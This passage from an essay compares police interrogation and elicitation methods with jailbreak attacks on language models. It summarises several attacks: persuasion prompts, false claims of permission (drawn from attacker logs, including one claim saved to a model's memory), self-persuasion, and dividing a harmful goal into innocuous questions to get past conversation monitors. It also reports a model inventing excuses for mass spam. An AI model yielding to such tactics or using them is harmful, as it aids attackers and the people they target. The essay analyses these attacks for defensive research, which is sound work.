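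Across all 149 interviews, interviewees cooperated and disclosed more when interviewers used more of the taught techniques. But that analysis combined rapport with questioning and memory techniques, so it does not isolate the effect of rapport. As with ORBIT, the direction of causation is also unclear.

### Why rapport might make people talk

One explanation is that people often push back when someone threatens their freedom to decide, a response psychologists call reactance. Insisting on an answer gives the suspect something to resist, and stressing the right to stay silent avoids this. Hope and colleagues argue that patience may therefore be the fastest approach even in an emergency, if pressure would make the suspect stop talking. Meissner and colleagues report that in later analyses of the terrorism interviews, the ORBIT skills were also associated with suspects making less use of tactics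 to resist questioning.

The other explanation is that trust makes talking feel safer. According to *How and why humans trust*, a meta-analysis, definitions of trust share a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else. A suspect or informant who talks is vulnerable because the listener could misuse the information. Meissner and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which people disclosed more after recalling someone close whom they trusted. They also describe an experiment comparing a reassuring approach with one designed to increase fear and a sense of futility. The reassuring approach lowered anxiety and increased rapport, but both approaches drew out more details than direct questioning, so feeling safe is not the only thing that gets people to talk.

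Neither explanation transfers easily to a language model. A model risks nothing by answering, and there is no clear reason to think it refuses in order to protect its freedom of choice. Friendliness could still affect it if it has learned from human text that friendly messages tend to get friendly replies.

### A compliment and a family tie

Liking and unity are two of the seven principles that Meincke and colleagues tested. Praise raised compliance from 19% to 26%, and a claim of kinship or shared identity raised it from 23% to 45%. The effect of praise is small but unlikely to be chance, because each comparison rests on 18,000 conversations. The reasoning that the models generated before answering sometimes included descriptions of the tactic, such as "The user is trying to butter me up."

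The larger effect of unity is weak evidence that a relationship matters to a model. In the team's published example, the model plays a fictional character, and the request comes from either a stranger or a relative of that character. The prompt changes the story without building any rapport with the model, and people in stories usually help their relatives. The closest human comparison is the experiment on similarity, but those students had met the interviewer and talked about themselves. The gap between praise and kinship may also reflect how the team worded the two prompts.

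Attackers seem to use flattery more than these numbers justify. When researchers have language models attack other models, the attackers flatter their targets or build rapport with them most of the time. This frequent use does not show that flattery helps, because an attacker that opens every conversation with a compliment will have used one in its failures as well as its successes.

### Three turns of rapport between models

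One sentence of praise is a poor test of rapport, because interviewers build rapport over many exchanges. None of ORBIT's five strategies consists of praise, and based on the informant calls, friendliness alone would probably have little effect. A fairer test would give the model a whole friendly conversation before the request.

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) came closer to this in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*. They paired two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3) and had one try to win the other's trust. In some runs, the first copy made friendly conversation for three turns. In others, the researchers inserted a friendly dialogue they had written, or used the system prompt to tell the second copy that the two already had a relationship, such as a long collaboration. They also combined the system prompt with live conversation.

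The researchers then measured trust in three ways. They gave the second copy an 18-item questionnaire that psychologists use with couples. They had it play investment games, in which it could hand over part of a budget of up to $100,000 for a possible return. Finally, they tested whether the first copy could change the second copy's answers to 434 disputed factual questions and 1,225 comparisons of politicians. For each question, they used the same persuasive message in every condition, so only the context differed.

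Every way of building trust made the models significantly easier to persuade, even though the persuasive message already changed 23% to 78% of answers without any friendly context, depending on the model and question set. The other measures gave mixed results. GPT-4o reported much more faith in its partner after friendly conversation, while DeepSeek's questionnaire answers barely changed. In the games with larger budgets, DeepSeek invested less after the trust-building than without it.

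Across the different ways of building trust, the questionnaire, the games and the persuasion test were weakly or strongly negatively correlated. If friendly conversation put a model into a general state of trust, the three should have risen together. The results also mean that asking a model how much it trusts someone reveals little about how easily that person could sway it. People's answers about trust do not always match their behavior either.

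The persuasion result is the best evidence here that friendly context affects a model, but none of the questions asked for forbidden content. Changing an answer about a politician is much easier than overcoming a trained refusal. The comparison condition also had no earlier conversation, so some of the effect could come from having any conversation first. A neutral chat of the same length would have tested that. Jordan found that even a harmless earlier question can matter.

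### A relationship or a kind of conversation

Buyl and colleagues' results fit the idea that friendly text changes what kind of conversation the model is continuing. The system prompt worked even without a friendly exchange, and so did a dialogue in which the researchers had written the model's lines. It also made little difference whether the first copy was told to use empathy, told to use humor, or given no instructions. Rapport in people depends on how the other person has treated them, but a description of a good relationship was enough for these models, much as a fictional relative was enough in the unity condition.

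This explanation applies to more than the topic of the conversation. The friendly exchanges may have made the conversation resemble one between colleagues, who usually accept each other's arguments. The exchanges could not have made the questions that followed look more legitimate, because they were unrelated to those questions.

A relationship described to a model is arguably as real as one built turn by turn, since both consist entirely of text. The strongest evidence that conversation adds something of its own is that live rapport combined with the system prompt was generally the most persuasive condition, but this may be because two friendly cues are stronger than one.

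Current evidence suggests that the mechanism behind rapport in humans probably does not carry over to models, though friendly context can still make a model easier to influence. ORBIT's autonomy strategy could test this. Interviewers who remind suspects that they need not talk tend to learn more. If a model only continues the kind of conversation it is given, telling it that it may refuse should make refusal look like a normal reply, so compliance should stay the same or fall. If compliance rose instead, models would have learned something closer to the human response than the results on praise suggest.

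## Reframing the request

An accusatorial interrogator often offers the suspect an account of the crime that makes it look excusable, which interrogation manuals call a theme. An attacker can do something similar with a language model by claiming a respectable purpose for a harmful request. Unlike a suspect, who usually knows what he did, the model often has only the user's word for who is asking and why.

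### Themes and the promises people hear in them

An interrogator might tell someone suspected of workplace theft that nobody could support a family on such low pay and that the company is to blame. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, by Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, describes how trainers have scripted themes for auto theft, blackmail, arson, fraud and other crimes. In a survey described in the paper, 631 North American investigators rated offering suspects sympathy and moral excuses as something they often did.

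Themes are a form of minimization, but *On the road (to admission)* (2019), a study of about 45 hours of recorded American interrogations, points out that "minimization" covers a wide range of techniques. A result for one technique may not hold for the others.

American courts generally exclude confessions that police obtain by promising leniency, but they usually accept minimization. The manuals advise interrogators to play down how wrong the act was without playing down its legal seriousness, a distinction that protects suspects only if they notice it.

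In *Police Interrogations and Confessions*, Kassin and McNall (1991) had students read an interrogation transcript and estimate the suspect's sentence. In different versions, the interrogator promised leniency, threatened punishment, minimized the crime, exaggerated the evidence and charges, or did none of these. Students expected a light sentence after minimization, as they did after an explicit promise, although the minimizing interrogator had promised nothing. In a further experiment, mock jurors discounted a confession that followed a threat. They convicted more often when the confession followed a promise or minimization, so they did not seem to regard either tactic as a reason to doubt the confession.

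Psychologists call this kind of inference pragmatic implication. People who hear that a flimsy shelf weakened under the weight of books often later remember that it broke. Defenders of the Reid technique argue that suspects who expect leniency are engaging in wishful thinking. But the students drew the same inference about a stranger's case, in which they had nothing to gain.

Timothy Luke and Fabiana Alceste later examined how the inference works in six studies with more than 3,300 participants, summarized in Palo Alto University's *Minimization techniques can maximize the chance of a coerced confession*. Moral excuses lowered the expected sentence by about a third of a standard deviation because they made the crime seem less severe. Telling the suspect that honesty would help had a more direct effect, and 46% of readers mistook it for an actual promise. Warning readers that police cannot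 promise leniency corrected their expectations when the interrogator had made an explicit promise. A warning about minimization shifted expectations in general instead of correcting the ones that minimization had distorted.

Expected punishment may not fully explain why leniency makes people more likely to advise confessing. In *Pragmatic implication in the interrogation room*, adults and juveniles were both about three times more likely to advise a suspect to confess when the interrogator stated or implied leniency. The adults also expected a lighter sentence, but the juveniles' expectations did not change significantly. Something else may have influenced the juveniles' advice, such as how fair the interrogator seemed to them.

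### The cheating experiment

Advising a fictional suspect is much easier than deciding whether to sign a statement oneself. Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, had 330 students face the harder decision. Each student was paired with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers, and the two were supposed to solve some logic problems together and others alone. In the guilty condition, the partner asked for help with a problem meant to be solved alone, and most students gave it. In the innocent condition, the partner never asked.

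An experimenter who did not know which students were guilty then accused each of them of sharing answers. He said that the professor in charge was upset and might treat the matter as cheating, and asked each student to sign a confession. With some students he used minimization, offering sympathy and excuses and suggesting that signing was in their interest. He offered others a deal. If they signed, the matter would be settled quickly and they would have to do one more unpaid session, but if they refused, he would bring in the professor. The remaining students got either both tactics or neither.

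The table gives the confession rates that Russano and colleagues found, with the ratio of true to false confessions, which they call diagnosticity.

| Tactic | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46% | 6% | 7.67 |
| Deal | 72% | 14% | 5.14 |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% | 4.50 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.02 |

Minimization produced many more true confessions, which helps explain why interrogators like it, but it also tripled the rate of false ones. At these rates, if half of all suspects were guilty, about 12% of confessions would be false with neither tactic, 18% with minimization alone and 33% with both.

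The groups averaged only 37 students, so the 6% represents two or three people. The analysis found no significant difference between the effects of minimization on guilty and innocent students. In the minimizing script, the experimenter also suggested that signing was in the student's interest, which comes close to a promise, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of excuses. And a charge of cheating is far less serious than a charge of murder. Still, in a meta-analysis that Kassin and colleagues cite, minimization also multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.61 compared with direct questioning, and by 4.00 compared with information-gathering interviews. They also cite a 2022 study in which minimization worked especially well after the interviewer had built rapport.

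### Giving a model a reason to help

An attacker who reframes a request asks for the same content but changes the apparent reason for wanting it. They might present the request as part of a novel, a university assignment, a safety test or a job they claim to have permission to do.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) reports how often such frames worked when 48 master's students spent two hours each attacking Minerva-7B, a small Italian model. Role-play or a fictional setting appeared in 51% of the 1,364 conversations, and 15.1% of those succeeded. Attempts that claimed special privileges, such as administrator access, succeeded 11.0% of the time, and plain requests 6.4%. Most conversations mixed several techniques, and the students chose which to use on which task, so the frames may not explain the differences between these rates. Giving the request a harmless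 purpose, such as research, was the only technique that appeared in successful attacks on all nine tasks, but it was also one of the most popular, which gave it more chances to succeed.

Meincke and colleagues give better evidence, because they compared each persuasive prompt with a matched control. Authority raised compliance from 25% to 35%. In the published example, the model plays a character in a scene with a famous scientist and a stranger, and the two prompts differ only in which of them asks the question. Social proof raised compliance from 57% to 76%. In that example, both prompts described the topic as common in university courses, and the persuasive one added that students often look for different approaches to it.

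Both results could come from ordinary inference about the person asking. A scientist is more likely than a stranger to have a legitimate use for the answer, and a question that many students ask is more likely to come from a student. Neither result requires a model to defer to authority or follow the crowd, although it might also do those things.

Some frames may also work better than others, judging by the control prompts. If the published examples are typical, compliance was highest when the control prompt already set the question in a university, and a stranger's request inside a fictional scene got about half the compliance of the bare request. But the prompts differ in other ways too, so framing may not be the only cause.

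Claiming authority can also make a model more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) added a sentence to requests about criminal matters saying they came from a lawyer or a supreme court. The Llama, Gemma and Apertus models refused significantly more often. The fourth model, Qwen 3, almost never refused, with or without the sentence. For Gemma and Apertus, the polite institutional claim caused more refusals than text that openly tried to override the model's safety training. All four models were small enough for an organization to run on its own computers. The three that refused more may have learned to associate legal language with sensitive subjects, or official claims with attempts at manipulation.

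### Claims of permission in attackers' own logs

Real attackers often use very plain frames. In August 2026, the security research group Cisco Talos published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs that AI coding tools had left on attackers' computers. Talos reported that the attackers got around refusals without sophisticated tricks, most of the time by simply saying "I'm allowed to do this." Claiming to own the targeted equipment was often enough, as was describing the work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a program in which a company pays outsiders to report security flaws. One fraud operator saved a general claim of authorization in the model's memory, so that it applied to every later session.

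The logs show what attackers do outside the laboratory, but they don't provide a success rate because Cisco Talos does not count the claims that failed. The collection also covers only attackers careless enough to leave logs behind. There is no control condition, so some of the requests might have succeeded without any claim. Some models resisted. When one user asked for tests of a company's systems, the model asked for a link to the bug bounty program or a written agreement on what the user could test. Another attacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to one without safety training.

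Some of the claims were true or probably true. One user's files listed the systems that a private bug bounty program allowed researchers to test, the systems it put off limits, and the payment for each kind of flaw. Cisco Talos judged this user to be a legitimate researcher, and the model cooperated throughout. In other cases, even with the complete logs, the analysts could not tell whether a person was working for a client or had invented the client to get help.

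Sometimes the rest of the conversation contradicted the claim. One user said he was testing the defenses of his own home network and asked for a tool that floods a server with traffic. He later complained that his bots were not connecting, and judging by the logs, he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model then began to object, but it had already written the basic tool.

### Models that supply the justification

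In another of these logs, an operator wanted to send mass email to tens of millions of addresses. The model first objected that the people on the lists had never signed up, and called the plan close to phishing. When the operator claimed that they were former users of his own website, the model reversed itself and wrote that "the ethical question evaporates". It also suggested that the names on the data files, which pointed to other companies, were only internal labels. The operator had not said this, and other material in the files contradicted it. This new excuse may have resulted from the model's change of position, but it then remained in the conversation as a reason to continue.

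Researchers have tried to induce this kind of self-justification deliberately. In 2026, reports circulated that models complied in 84% of cases when attackers got them to justify a request themselves. The figure comes from *Self-Persuasion* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), and a longer paper, *Exploring Cognitive Vulnerabilities* (2025), gives more detail. It averages results from five models that were small or are now old, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The best earlier attack in the comparison reached 73%. The earlier attacks differed from the new one in more than who wrote the justification, so the 11-point gap does not measure the effect of self-persuasion.

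The idea comes from research on people. In Anthony Greenwald's cognitive response theory, a message persuades through the thoughts it prompts in the listener, so arguments people come up with themselves should influence them more than arguments they hear. According to dissonance theory, people are uncomfortable saying one thing while believing another, and may change the belief to resolve the conflict. In the best-known experiment, from 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. The students who got $1 later rated the task more enjoyable than those who got $20 did, presumably because $1 was too little to justify the lie.

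*Exploring Cognitive Vulnerabilities* hypothesizes that models experience a form of dissonance. A high success rate is poor evidence for that because it measures only whether the model complied, whereas studies of dissonance in people measure a change of attitude after the person has spoken. The justification could also work as a precedent, like any other cooperative reply in the conversation history. Attributing the same words to the user would help distinguish the two explanations.

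### What the suspect knows and the model does not

Minimization changes the consequences a suspect expects, but it rarely changes what he knows he did. The students in the cheating experiment knew whether they had shared an answer, and those who signed false confessions did so because signing seemed the better option. A user's stated purpose, by contrast, gives a model evidence about facts it cannot observe, and that evidence may be false.

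A closer human comparison is a locksmith asked by a stranger to open a front door. The locksmith is more concerned with who lives there than with the consequences of opening it. "I've lost my keys" is a good reason to help if it is true, and a locksmith who ignored all such explanations would be useless to the people who most need one.

Unlike an innocent person's confession, which is always a mistake, a model's decision to help after reading a stated purpose may be right. An attack success rate therefore cannot show on its own whether a model is too trusting. A test of reframing should also measure how often the model helps honest users who give the same reason, just as the cheating experiment measured each tactic's effect on both the guilty and the innocent.

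In such a test, though, an honest user and an attacker could send the same words. Guilty and innocent students behaved differently under the same questioning because they knew different things, but a model that receives two identical conversations will comply with both at the same rate, whatever its training. It can tell the two users apart only if their conversations differ, as they did when the man with the home network mentioned his bots.

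### Why training does not remove the problem

How much a model should trust a stated purpose depends on who states it. By Bayes' rule,

P(honest | claim) / P(dishonest | claim) = [P(honest) / P(dishonest)] × [P(claim | honest) / P(claim | dishonest)]

The left side is the odds that a user who makes the claim is honest. The first factor on the right is the odds before the claim, and the second is the rate at which honest users make it divided by the rate at which dishonest users do. Suppose nine in ten people who ask a certain security question are honest, and half of the honest ones and all of the attackers say they have permission. The odds fall from 9 to 4.5, so the chance that the user is honest drops from 90% to about 82%. The claim is then a reason for slightly more caution, and the small models that refused users who claimed to be lawyers were at least moving in a defensible direction.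 If attackers seldom claimed permission, the claim would be a reason to trust the user more.

The second factor also changes with the model. If a claim reliably gets results, more attackers use it, and it becomes weaker evidence. Training a model to distrust one phrasing may then push attackers to another, while honest users keep using the first because they don't know it has become suspect.

When a single success could be catastrophic, a developer can avoid the problem by training the model to refuse whatever the reason. This affects few honest users, because few need a chatbot's help to make a weapon of mass destruction. Requests that are useful to many people but dangerous in the hands of a few are harder to handle, as in computer security, medicine and the study of crime. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a case from July 2026 in which the AI company Hugging Face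 was investigating a breach of its systems and its main cloud model refused to analyze the forensic data.

Refusals can also hurt people seeking help. For *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), researchers interviewed mental health professionals and people who had used language models for mental health support. Users felt especially invalidated when a model misread their intentions and treated them as risky or malicious. Models may also respond to who seems to be asking in ways that have nothing to do with risk. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), adding a persona such as a Black, Muslim or transgender person to a prompt made some models more likely to refuse harmless tasks, although refusals depended more on the model than on the persona.

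A model can ask about a request instead of trusting the user or refusing. A clinician in *Beyond the Single Turn* said she would respond to a worrying request by finding out what the person wanted from it, and some users said they would prefer a clarifying question to a refusal. Asking lets honest users explain themselves and may also lead an attacker to make a mistake. But the answer is only more text, and an attacker who made up a client to justify the request can probably make up a contract as evidence.

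Better evidence has to come from outside the conversation. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* argues that organizations should run security models under their own controls and be able to lift particular safeguards for authorized work. The employer, who knows who its analysts are, would then decide what they may ask for. A student or a novelist working alone has no employer to vouch for them, so the model still has to judge their stated purpose from the conversation.

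## Drawing out information without asking for it

Some interrogators lead a source to mention the information they need in ordinary conversation. Because the source never hears the important question, they cannot refuse to answer it. Attackers can similarly hide a goal from a language model by dividing it into questions that each look harmless, whereas a user who gives the model a reason for a request still reveals the request.

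### How Hanns Scharff questioned pilots

Hanns Scharff interrogated captured American fighter pilots for the Luftwaffe from 1943. He had worked in sales in South Africa before the war and spoke fluent English, and he learned the job by watching other interrogators. After the war he explained his methods to the Pentagon. CREST, a British research center on security threats, quotes him on how to find out whether a pilot's plane had carried bombs. Scharff said the pilot would never answer a direct question but would probably let the answer slip while chatting, "without even knowing what he said".

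Scharff noticed that prisoners resisted in three ways. They said little, they tried to work out what he wanted so they could withhold it, and they saw no point in withholding what he already knew. He could exploit the third because the Luftwaffe kept detailed files on Allied airmen. He would ask questions he could already answer from the files, give the answers himself, and continue until he reached one he couldn't answer. By then many prisoners assumed he knew that answer too, and gave it to him.

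Researchers have turned his approach into five tactics, which they call the Scharff technique:

- The interviewer is friendly and treats the source as an equal.
- The interviewer does not press for answers, but tells stories that leave openings for the source to fill.
- The interviewer gives the impression of already knowing everything.
- The interviewer makes claims for the source to confirm or deny, in place of direct questions.
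- When the source reveals something new, the interviewer treats it as unimportant or already known.

May and Granhag (2016) describe the core of the technique as giving the impression that the interviewer already knows everything, and they give two ways to do this. The interviewer can say they already have most of the important information, or can simply start presenting what they have. Either approach should change what the source thinks is worth protecting. A source who hears only direct questions will conclude that the interviewer knows very little and that almost any answer would be a real contribution. After hearing a long and accurate account, however, the source cannot look cooperative by repeating it and has to add something. Presenting claims for the source to confirm also helps, because confirming a claim feels less like informing than answering a question does.

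The five tactics leave out part of what Scharff did. Interrogators at his center warned new prisoners that anyone who gave only a name, rank and serial number might be a spy, and that the Luftwaffe would have to hand spies over to the Gestapo. Scharff then presented himself as a friend who wanted to prevent this and needed only a few details. His wartime record is therefore poor evidence that friendliness and storytelling work without a threat.

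### The three parts of elicitation

Researchers define elicitation by three results. The interviewer gets new and accurate information, the source remains unaware of what the interviewer wants to know, and the source underestimates how much new information they gave. Each can happen without the others. For example, a direct question may get a new and accurate answer from a source who knows both what the interviewer wants and how much they've revealed.

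In most of the experiments, volunteers play a source who knows some details of a terrorist attack that a group is planning. The source needs help from the police and so has to offer something, but has friends in the group and does not want to reveal everything. Luke (2020), in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, pooled this research and concluded that the Scharff technique elicits more new information, makes the interviewer seem more knowledgeable and leads people to underestimate what they have revealed. The first and last of these are parts of the definition, but Luke's conclusions do not cover the remaining part, which is keeping the source unaware of the interviewer's aims. Luke also suggests that researchers study the elements of Scharff's wartime practice left out so far, and develop measures closer to practical results.

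Interviewers can learn the technique quickly. In *Eliciting information from human sources*, Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Kleinman (2017) trained half of a group of 64 Norwegian police officers experienced in handling informants to use it. All the officers then interviewed police trainees playing sources. The trained officers asked few or no direct questions, seemed less eager for information and collected more of it than colleagues who used their own methods.

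A follow-up with Norwegian military intelligence officers, reviewed in the police magazine Blue Line, had more mixed results. Thirty-seven officers, about half of whom had attended a two-and-a-half-hour training session, each interviewed two students by telephone. The untrained officers asked many direct questions, put pressure on their sources and showed disappointment with what they got. Even so, their sources gave them an average of 4.2 new pieces of information, compared with 4.9 for the trained officers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trained officers' interviews were about four minutes shorter, and their sources talked less.

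Training made the officers' aims seem harder to understand. Sources rated trained officers at 4.0 and untrained officers at 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant very easy to understand. But when the researchers compared what sources thought the officers wanted with the officers' own lists of aims, sources had guessed equally well for both groups.

On the third part of the definition, the trained officers' sources thought they had revealed 5.4 new pieces of information, close to the true 4.9. The untrained officers' sources thought they had revealed 7.3, when they had revealed 4.2. The technique therefore removed the large overestimate that direct questioning had produced, but it did not make the average source underestimate how much they had revealed. This could still help an interviewer who wants a second meeting, since a source who feels they have given away too much may not come back.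 In this study, however, both groups of sources were equally willing to talk again.

The evidence for the technique as a whole is fairly good, but many of the experiments come from the team that devised the five-part version, and the sources in them are volunteers with a sheet of facts and a small cash bonus at stake. It is also unclear which tactics make the technique effective. The military officers who presented more information at the start were harder for their sources to read, and those sources underestimated their own contribution more, but the officers did not collect more new information.

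### A surprise party in five questions

Suppose a family uses an AI assistant that can see everyone's calendar, messages and shopping lists. The family is planning a surprise party for Maya on Saturday and has told the assistant not to reveal it. Maya suspects something and asks five questions over breakfast:

- Is the car free on Saturday evening? (No, her father has it from five.)
- Does anyone need ice from the shop? (No, four bags are already on the list.)
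- Can her brother come to the cinema on Saturday? (No, he is busy until late.)
- Are the folding chairs still in the garage? (No, they are in the hall.)
- Is her aunt still visiting next month? (No, she is coming this weekend.)

Each answer is true and dull, and none mentions a party, but together they reveal the secret. A household assistant would seem odd if it refused to give any one of them.

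The arithmetic shows how this happens. Say that Maya starts with a 2% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 49, and that each answer is four times as likely if there is a party as if there isn't. If the answers are otherwise independent, her odds after n answers are

O_n = O_0 × 4^n

where O_0 is the starting odds. Her estimate of the chance of a party rises from 2% to 8%, then 25%, 57%, 84% and 95%. The fifth answer multiplies the odds by the same factor as the first, so no answer is more revealing than another. Nor would it help much to refuse the last question, which would leave her at 84% even if the refusal itself told her nothing. Real answers would be less even and would overlap more, but the principle holds whenever many weak clues point the same way.

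Someone who wants forbidden content from a model can divide a goal in the same way, so that the answers are harmful only when the attacker combines them afterward. The attacker has to know which pieces are needed and how they fit together, and someone who knows that much may need less help. But a second model can do part of this work, so the attacker's ignorance is a weaker safeguard than it once was.

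Dividing a goal achieves what Scharff wanted without most of his tactics. His prisoners had decided to say as little as possible, so he had to change their beliefs about what he knew. A model answers harmless questions from anyone, so the attacker doesn't need to be friendly or seem well informed. Making claims is the tactic that carries over most easily. Maya could remark that they must be having a quiet dinner at home on Saturday and wait for the assistant to correct her, since correcting mistakes is part of being helpful. Researchers could test whether a claim gets more out of a model than a question does by trying to get the same fact both ways.

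The other two parts of the definition have rough counterparts in a model, which may fail to infer what the user is after and may not notice how much it has given away. A model has one advantage, because all its answers are still in the conversation history, while a prisoner has to remember what he said on yesterday's walk. But the model may not have worked out what those answers imply, and nothing in an ordinary chat prompts it to do so.

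In studies with people, sources fill in a questionnaire about what the interviewer wanted and what they themselves revealed. To measure this in a model, researchers could stop a conversation at some point, ask the model the same two questions and compare its answers with the truth. The military officers' sources show why it would be worth recording the model's confidence as well as its guess. Researchers have also tested whether warning people about these tactics protects them, and a developer could put a similar warning in a system prompt.

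### The model as a suspect

*Chain of Attack* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) likens the target model, which has learned to refuse, to a suspect concealing a crime. Another language model plays the interrogator, using two attack strategies named after the two families of questioning. The table shows the paper's attack success rates, in percent, on 50 harmful requests. The last column gives the rates for the strongest earlier method that also needed no access to a model's internal workings. That method applies persuasion techniques within a single message.

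| Model | "Accusatorial" | "Information-gathering" | Either strategy | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 80 | 82 | 94 | 68 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74 | 86 | 92 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 88 | 96 | 88 |
| Claude | 12 | 26 | 36 | 6 |
| Gemini | 80 | 90 | 98 | 82 |

The main result is an average success rate of 83%, against 64% for the earlier method. The 83% counts a request as a success if either strategy worked in any of three attempts, which gives the attacker up to six chances. Separately, the strategies averaged 68% and 74%, which is still better than 64% but by a much smaller margin. (The paper gives 66% for the first, but its five rates average 68%.) None of the requests succeeded when the researchers simply asked. The models are now old, and the gap in success rates between Claude and the other four is larger than any gap between methods.

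The names of the strategies are misleading. The strategy that Yang and colleagues call accusatorial does not accuse the model of anything. It starts with a general subject and gradually goes deeper, much as Crescendo does, so it is closer to making small requests that lead to larger ones. The other strategy collects related pieces of information and then combines them. Because the questioner conceals the goal, it is more like elicitation than a real information-gathering interview, in which the person usually knows what the interviewer wants to learn about.

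Yang and colleagues report that the information-gathering strategy worked better than the accusatorial one, and attribute this to its lack of pressure. They found that the models' replies to the accusatorial strategy had become negative in tone by the fifth turn, and interpret this as emotional resistance. But a refusal is a negative reply, so the tone may show only that the models were refusing more often. On GPT-4o the accusatorial strategy worked better, and on Llama 2 the two strategies differed by only one request out of 50. These results should not count as evidence that the advantage of information-gathering interviews in people extends to models, because neither strategy reproduces the questioning it is named after.

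The paper's most useful observation is that some attacks failed because the model recognized, as the conversation went on, where the questions were leading and refused to say more on the subject. Yang and colleagues call this intent exposure, and they say it happens once the harmful content built up over several turns passes a threshold. Scharff's prisoners did something similar when they tried to work out what he was after. An attacker who prolongs the conversation to get more material also gives the model more evidence about the attacker.

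There is probably no single fixed threshold. The researchers generated 1,500 preparatory questions for one harmful goal, breaking into a government database, and measured harmfulness as similarity in meaning to that goal. Other goals might give different results. Similarity is also an imperfect measure of harm. A newspaper report about a break-in is close in meaning to a request for help with one, while a question about bags of ice has little in common with a question about a party. A defender who does not know the goal also cannot measure how similar the conversation is to it.

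### What a judge of the whole conversation would have to add up

A safeguard that checks one message at a time will miss a hidden goal if each message would be acceptable from an honest user. Yang and colleagues instead had GPT-4o read all of the user's messages and decide whether they revealed an intention to jailbreak the model. Across three target models, this filter reduced the average success rate from 86% to 17% for the accusatorial strategy and from 91% to 18% for the information-gathering strategy.

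This is good evidence that reading the user's messages together can expose an attack. But the comparison covers only attacks, so a filter that flagged every conversation about computer security would also have scored well on those requests.

The experiment also provides little evidence about attacks whose goal stays divided across turns. A judge scored each turn for harm from 1 to 10, and an attack succeeded only if a reply scored at least 8. Every success therefore contained at least one reply that was seriously harmful by itself. If an attacker had collected ten innocuous answers and assembled them elsewhere, the attack would have counted as a failure. The filter was tested on attacks that had to produce something openly harmful to succeed, and intent is easier to detect in those conversations than in ones that never produce anything openly harmful.

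A safeguard can read an entire conversation and still miss a divided goal. It might score each turn in context and raise an alarm when one passes a limit, or it might compare each turn with the one before and raise an alarm when a turn is clearly worse. Gradual deepening would probably trigger the second alarm at some point, since each question goes further than the last. Maya's questions would trigger neither, because they are equally mild and could come in any order, so the conversation never escalates.

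To catch her, the assistant would have to estimate what all the answers reveal together. In the example, this is a sum:

log O_n = log O_0 + log L_1 + log L_2 + … + log L_n

Here L_t is the probability of the answer at turn t if there is a party, divided by its probability if there isn't. Each term is small, and the assistant would stop answering when the total passed a limit, which would depend on how much the family minds the secret getting out.

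The assistant can calculate this total only for a secret it knows about. Maya's family told it what to protect, but a general-purpose model has no such instruction for most conversations, and the same set of answers may bring a user closer to many different ends, nearly all of them harmless. Developers can list a few catastrophic outcomes, such as a biological weapon, and have a monitor estimate how far the conversation has advanced each one. They can't do the same for every fraud or burglary. For those, a monitor has to guess the goal from the questions, which the attacker has chosen to make that hard. The arithmetic shows only that monitors can fail on divided requests, so how often they do has to be measured.

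Even for a known secret, any limit lets the questioner learn something without reaching it. If the assistant refuses to let Maya's estimate pass 90%, she can stop after the fourth question, at 84%, and look in the refrigerator.

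## Repeated pressure and invented evidence

Some interrogators hide their goal in the hope that the source will never think of refusing. An interrogator who has openly accused a suspect can no longer do this, but may keep asking, reject every denial and claim to have evidence that does not exist. Some innocent people confess under this treatment. Language models also give way to users who persist or make things up, although most of what wears a suspect down cannot affect a model.

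### Two kinds of false confession

Nobody knows how often innocent people confess, but records of overturned convictions show that it is not rare. According to Kassin and colleagues, a false confession by the convicted person or a co-defendant contributed to nearly 30% of the American wrongful convictions that DNA evidence has exposed. In a broader registry of more than 3,600 exonerations, 13% of the wrongly convicted had confessed. Both figures leave out people whose innocence came to light before trial.

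In a compliant false confession, suspects know they are innocent but confess to escape the situation, avoid a harsher punishment or get something they want, which can be as small as sleep, a phone call or permission to go home. In 1989, five teenagers confessed after long interrogations to attacking a jogger in New York's Central Park. They retracted their confessions immediately, but courts convicted them, and it took 13 years to clear their names.

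In an internalized false confession, suspects come to believe they may have committed the crime. Peter Reilly was 18 when he found his mother dead in 1973. After hours of questioning, police told him he had failed a polygraph test, which they presented as infallible. He began to doubt his memory, then said, "Well, it really looks like I did it," and finally described a vivid memory of killing her. Such beliefs often fade once the questioning ends, but some last for years.

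Known false confessions often follow long questioning. Steven Drizin and Richard Leo studied 125 proven false confessions and found records of the interrogation's length for 47. The average was 16.3 hours, including breaks, far longer than a typical interrogation. This does not prove that the extra hours caused the confessions. Innocent suspects may also be questioned longer because they have nothing to confess and keep denying the crime.

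Experiments give better evidence for one part of the explanation, lack of sleep. In 2016, Steven Frenda and colleagues kept some participants awake all night and let others sleep. In the morning, those who had stayed awake were more likely to sign a statement admitting something they had not done.

### Yield and shift

Gisli Gudjonsson developed a test to measure how people differ in interrogative suggestibility, the tendency to accept what a questioner implies and to change answers as a result. The person hears a story and answers questions about it, many of them misleading. The tester then says that some answers were wrong and asks the questions again. The yield score counts the misleading questions the person accepted the first time, and the shift score counts the answers that changed after the criticism.

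Yield is mostly related to cognitive abilities such as memory, while shift is related to anxiety and self-esteem. Someone can have an accurate memory and still abandon it when a person in authority seems dissatisfied.

In 2021, Henry Otgaar and colleagues pooled research on suggestibility and false confessions. In field studies, people who appeared to have confessed falsely scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on suggestibility than others. In experiments, the difference was only 0.33 standard deviations. Field researchers often cannot be sure that a confession was false, though, and laboratory researchers can apply only mild pressure.

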